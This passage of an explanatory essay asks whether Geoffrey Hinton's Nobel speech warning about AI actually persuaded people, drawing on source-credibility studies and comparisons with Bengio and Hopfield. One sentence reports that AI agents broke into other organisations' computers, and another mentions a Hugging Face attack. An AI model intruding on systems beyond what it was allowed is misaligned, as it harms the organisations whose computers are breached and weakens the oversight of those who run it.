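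After four weeks, the students in Hovland and Weiss's study still remembered much of what they had read but linked it less closely to its source. If Hinton's audience behaved the same way, the prize would have helped his three-minute speech mostly at first, and repeating the warning would matter more than giving it on a grand occasion.

Zhang's experiment shows a possible drawback of campaigning, although an endorsement in an election is an extreme case. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from plain information to calls for particular policies. The calls for action did not damage the scientist's credibility, except for a call to build more nuclear power stations. Hinton's demands for safety research probably do not hurt his credibility, but his remark to the *Guardian* that Donald Trump is "a corrupt, senile felon"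 may have lost him listeners he needs. None of these experiments tested a Nobel laureate's warning about AI.

### Why the speech cannot be separated from everything else

Hinton was famous for his warnings well before he spoke in Stockholm. In October 2025, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy suggested in *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* that he might be even more famous for the campaign he began in 2023 than for his research. It also noted that most governments seemed reluctant to act.

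After the speech, AI changed faster than Hinton's reputation did. Models became much more capable, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, and the heads of AI companies began to issue similar warnings. In the January debate, Lord Hunt opened with a warning from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and did not mention Hinton. The Hugging Face attack was an obvious reason for the senators' briefing, and Sanders might have invited Hinton to it even if he had not won the prize.

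Comparing Hinton with two colleagues gives a rough idea of the prize's effect. Bengio has similar fears and a Turing Award but no Nobel Prize, and he still signs the same letters and is quoted in the same debates. Hopfield shared the Nobel Prize with Hinton and said in 2024 that AI unnerved him, yet none of the politicians in the table mentioned him by name. This suggests that a long public campaign matters more than the prize. But the comparison covers only three people, and Hopfield was 91 when he won and has campaigned much less.

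A proper test would need two similar populations, only one of which had heard the speech. Researchers could still show the video to randomly chosen viewers, tell half of them that the speaker is a Nobel laureate, and ask for their opinions a month later. That would measure how persuasive the speech and the Nobel title are today. It would not show their effect in December 2024, because most people who heard the speech then already knew of Hinton.
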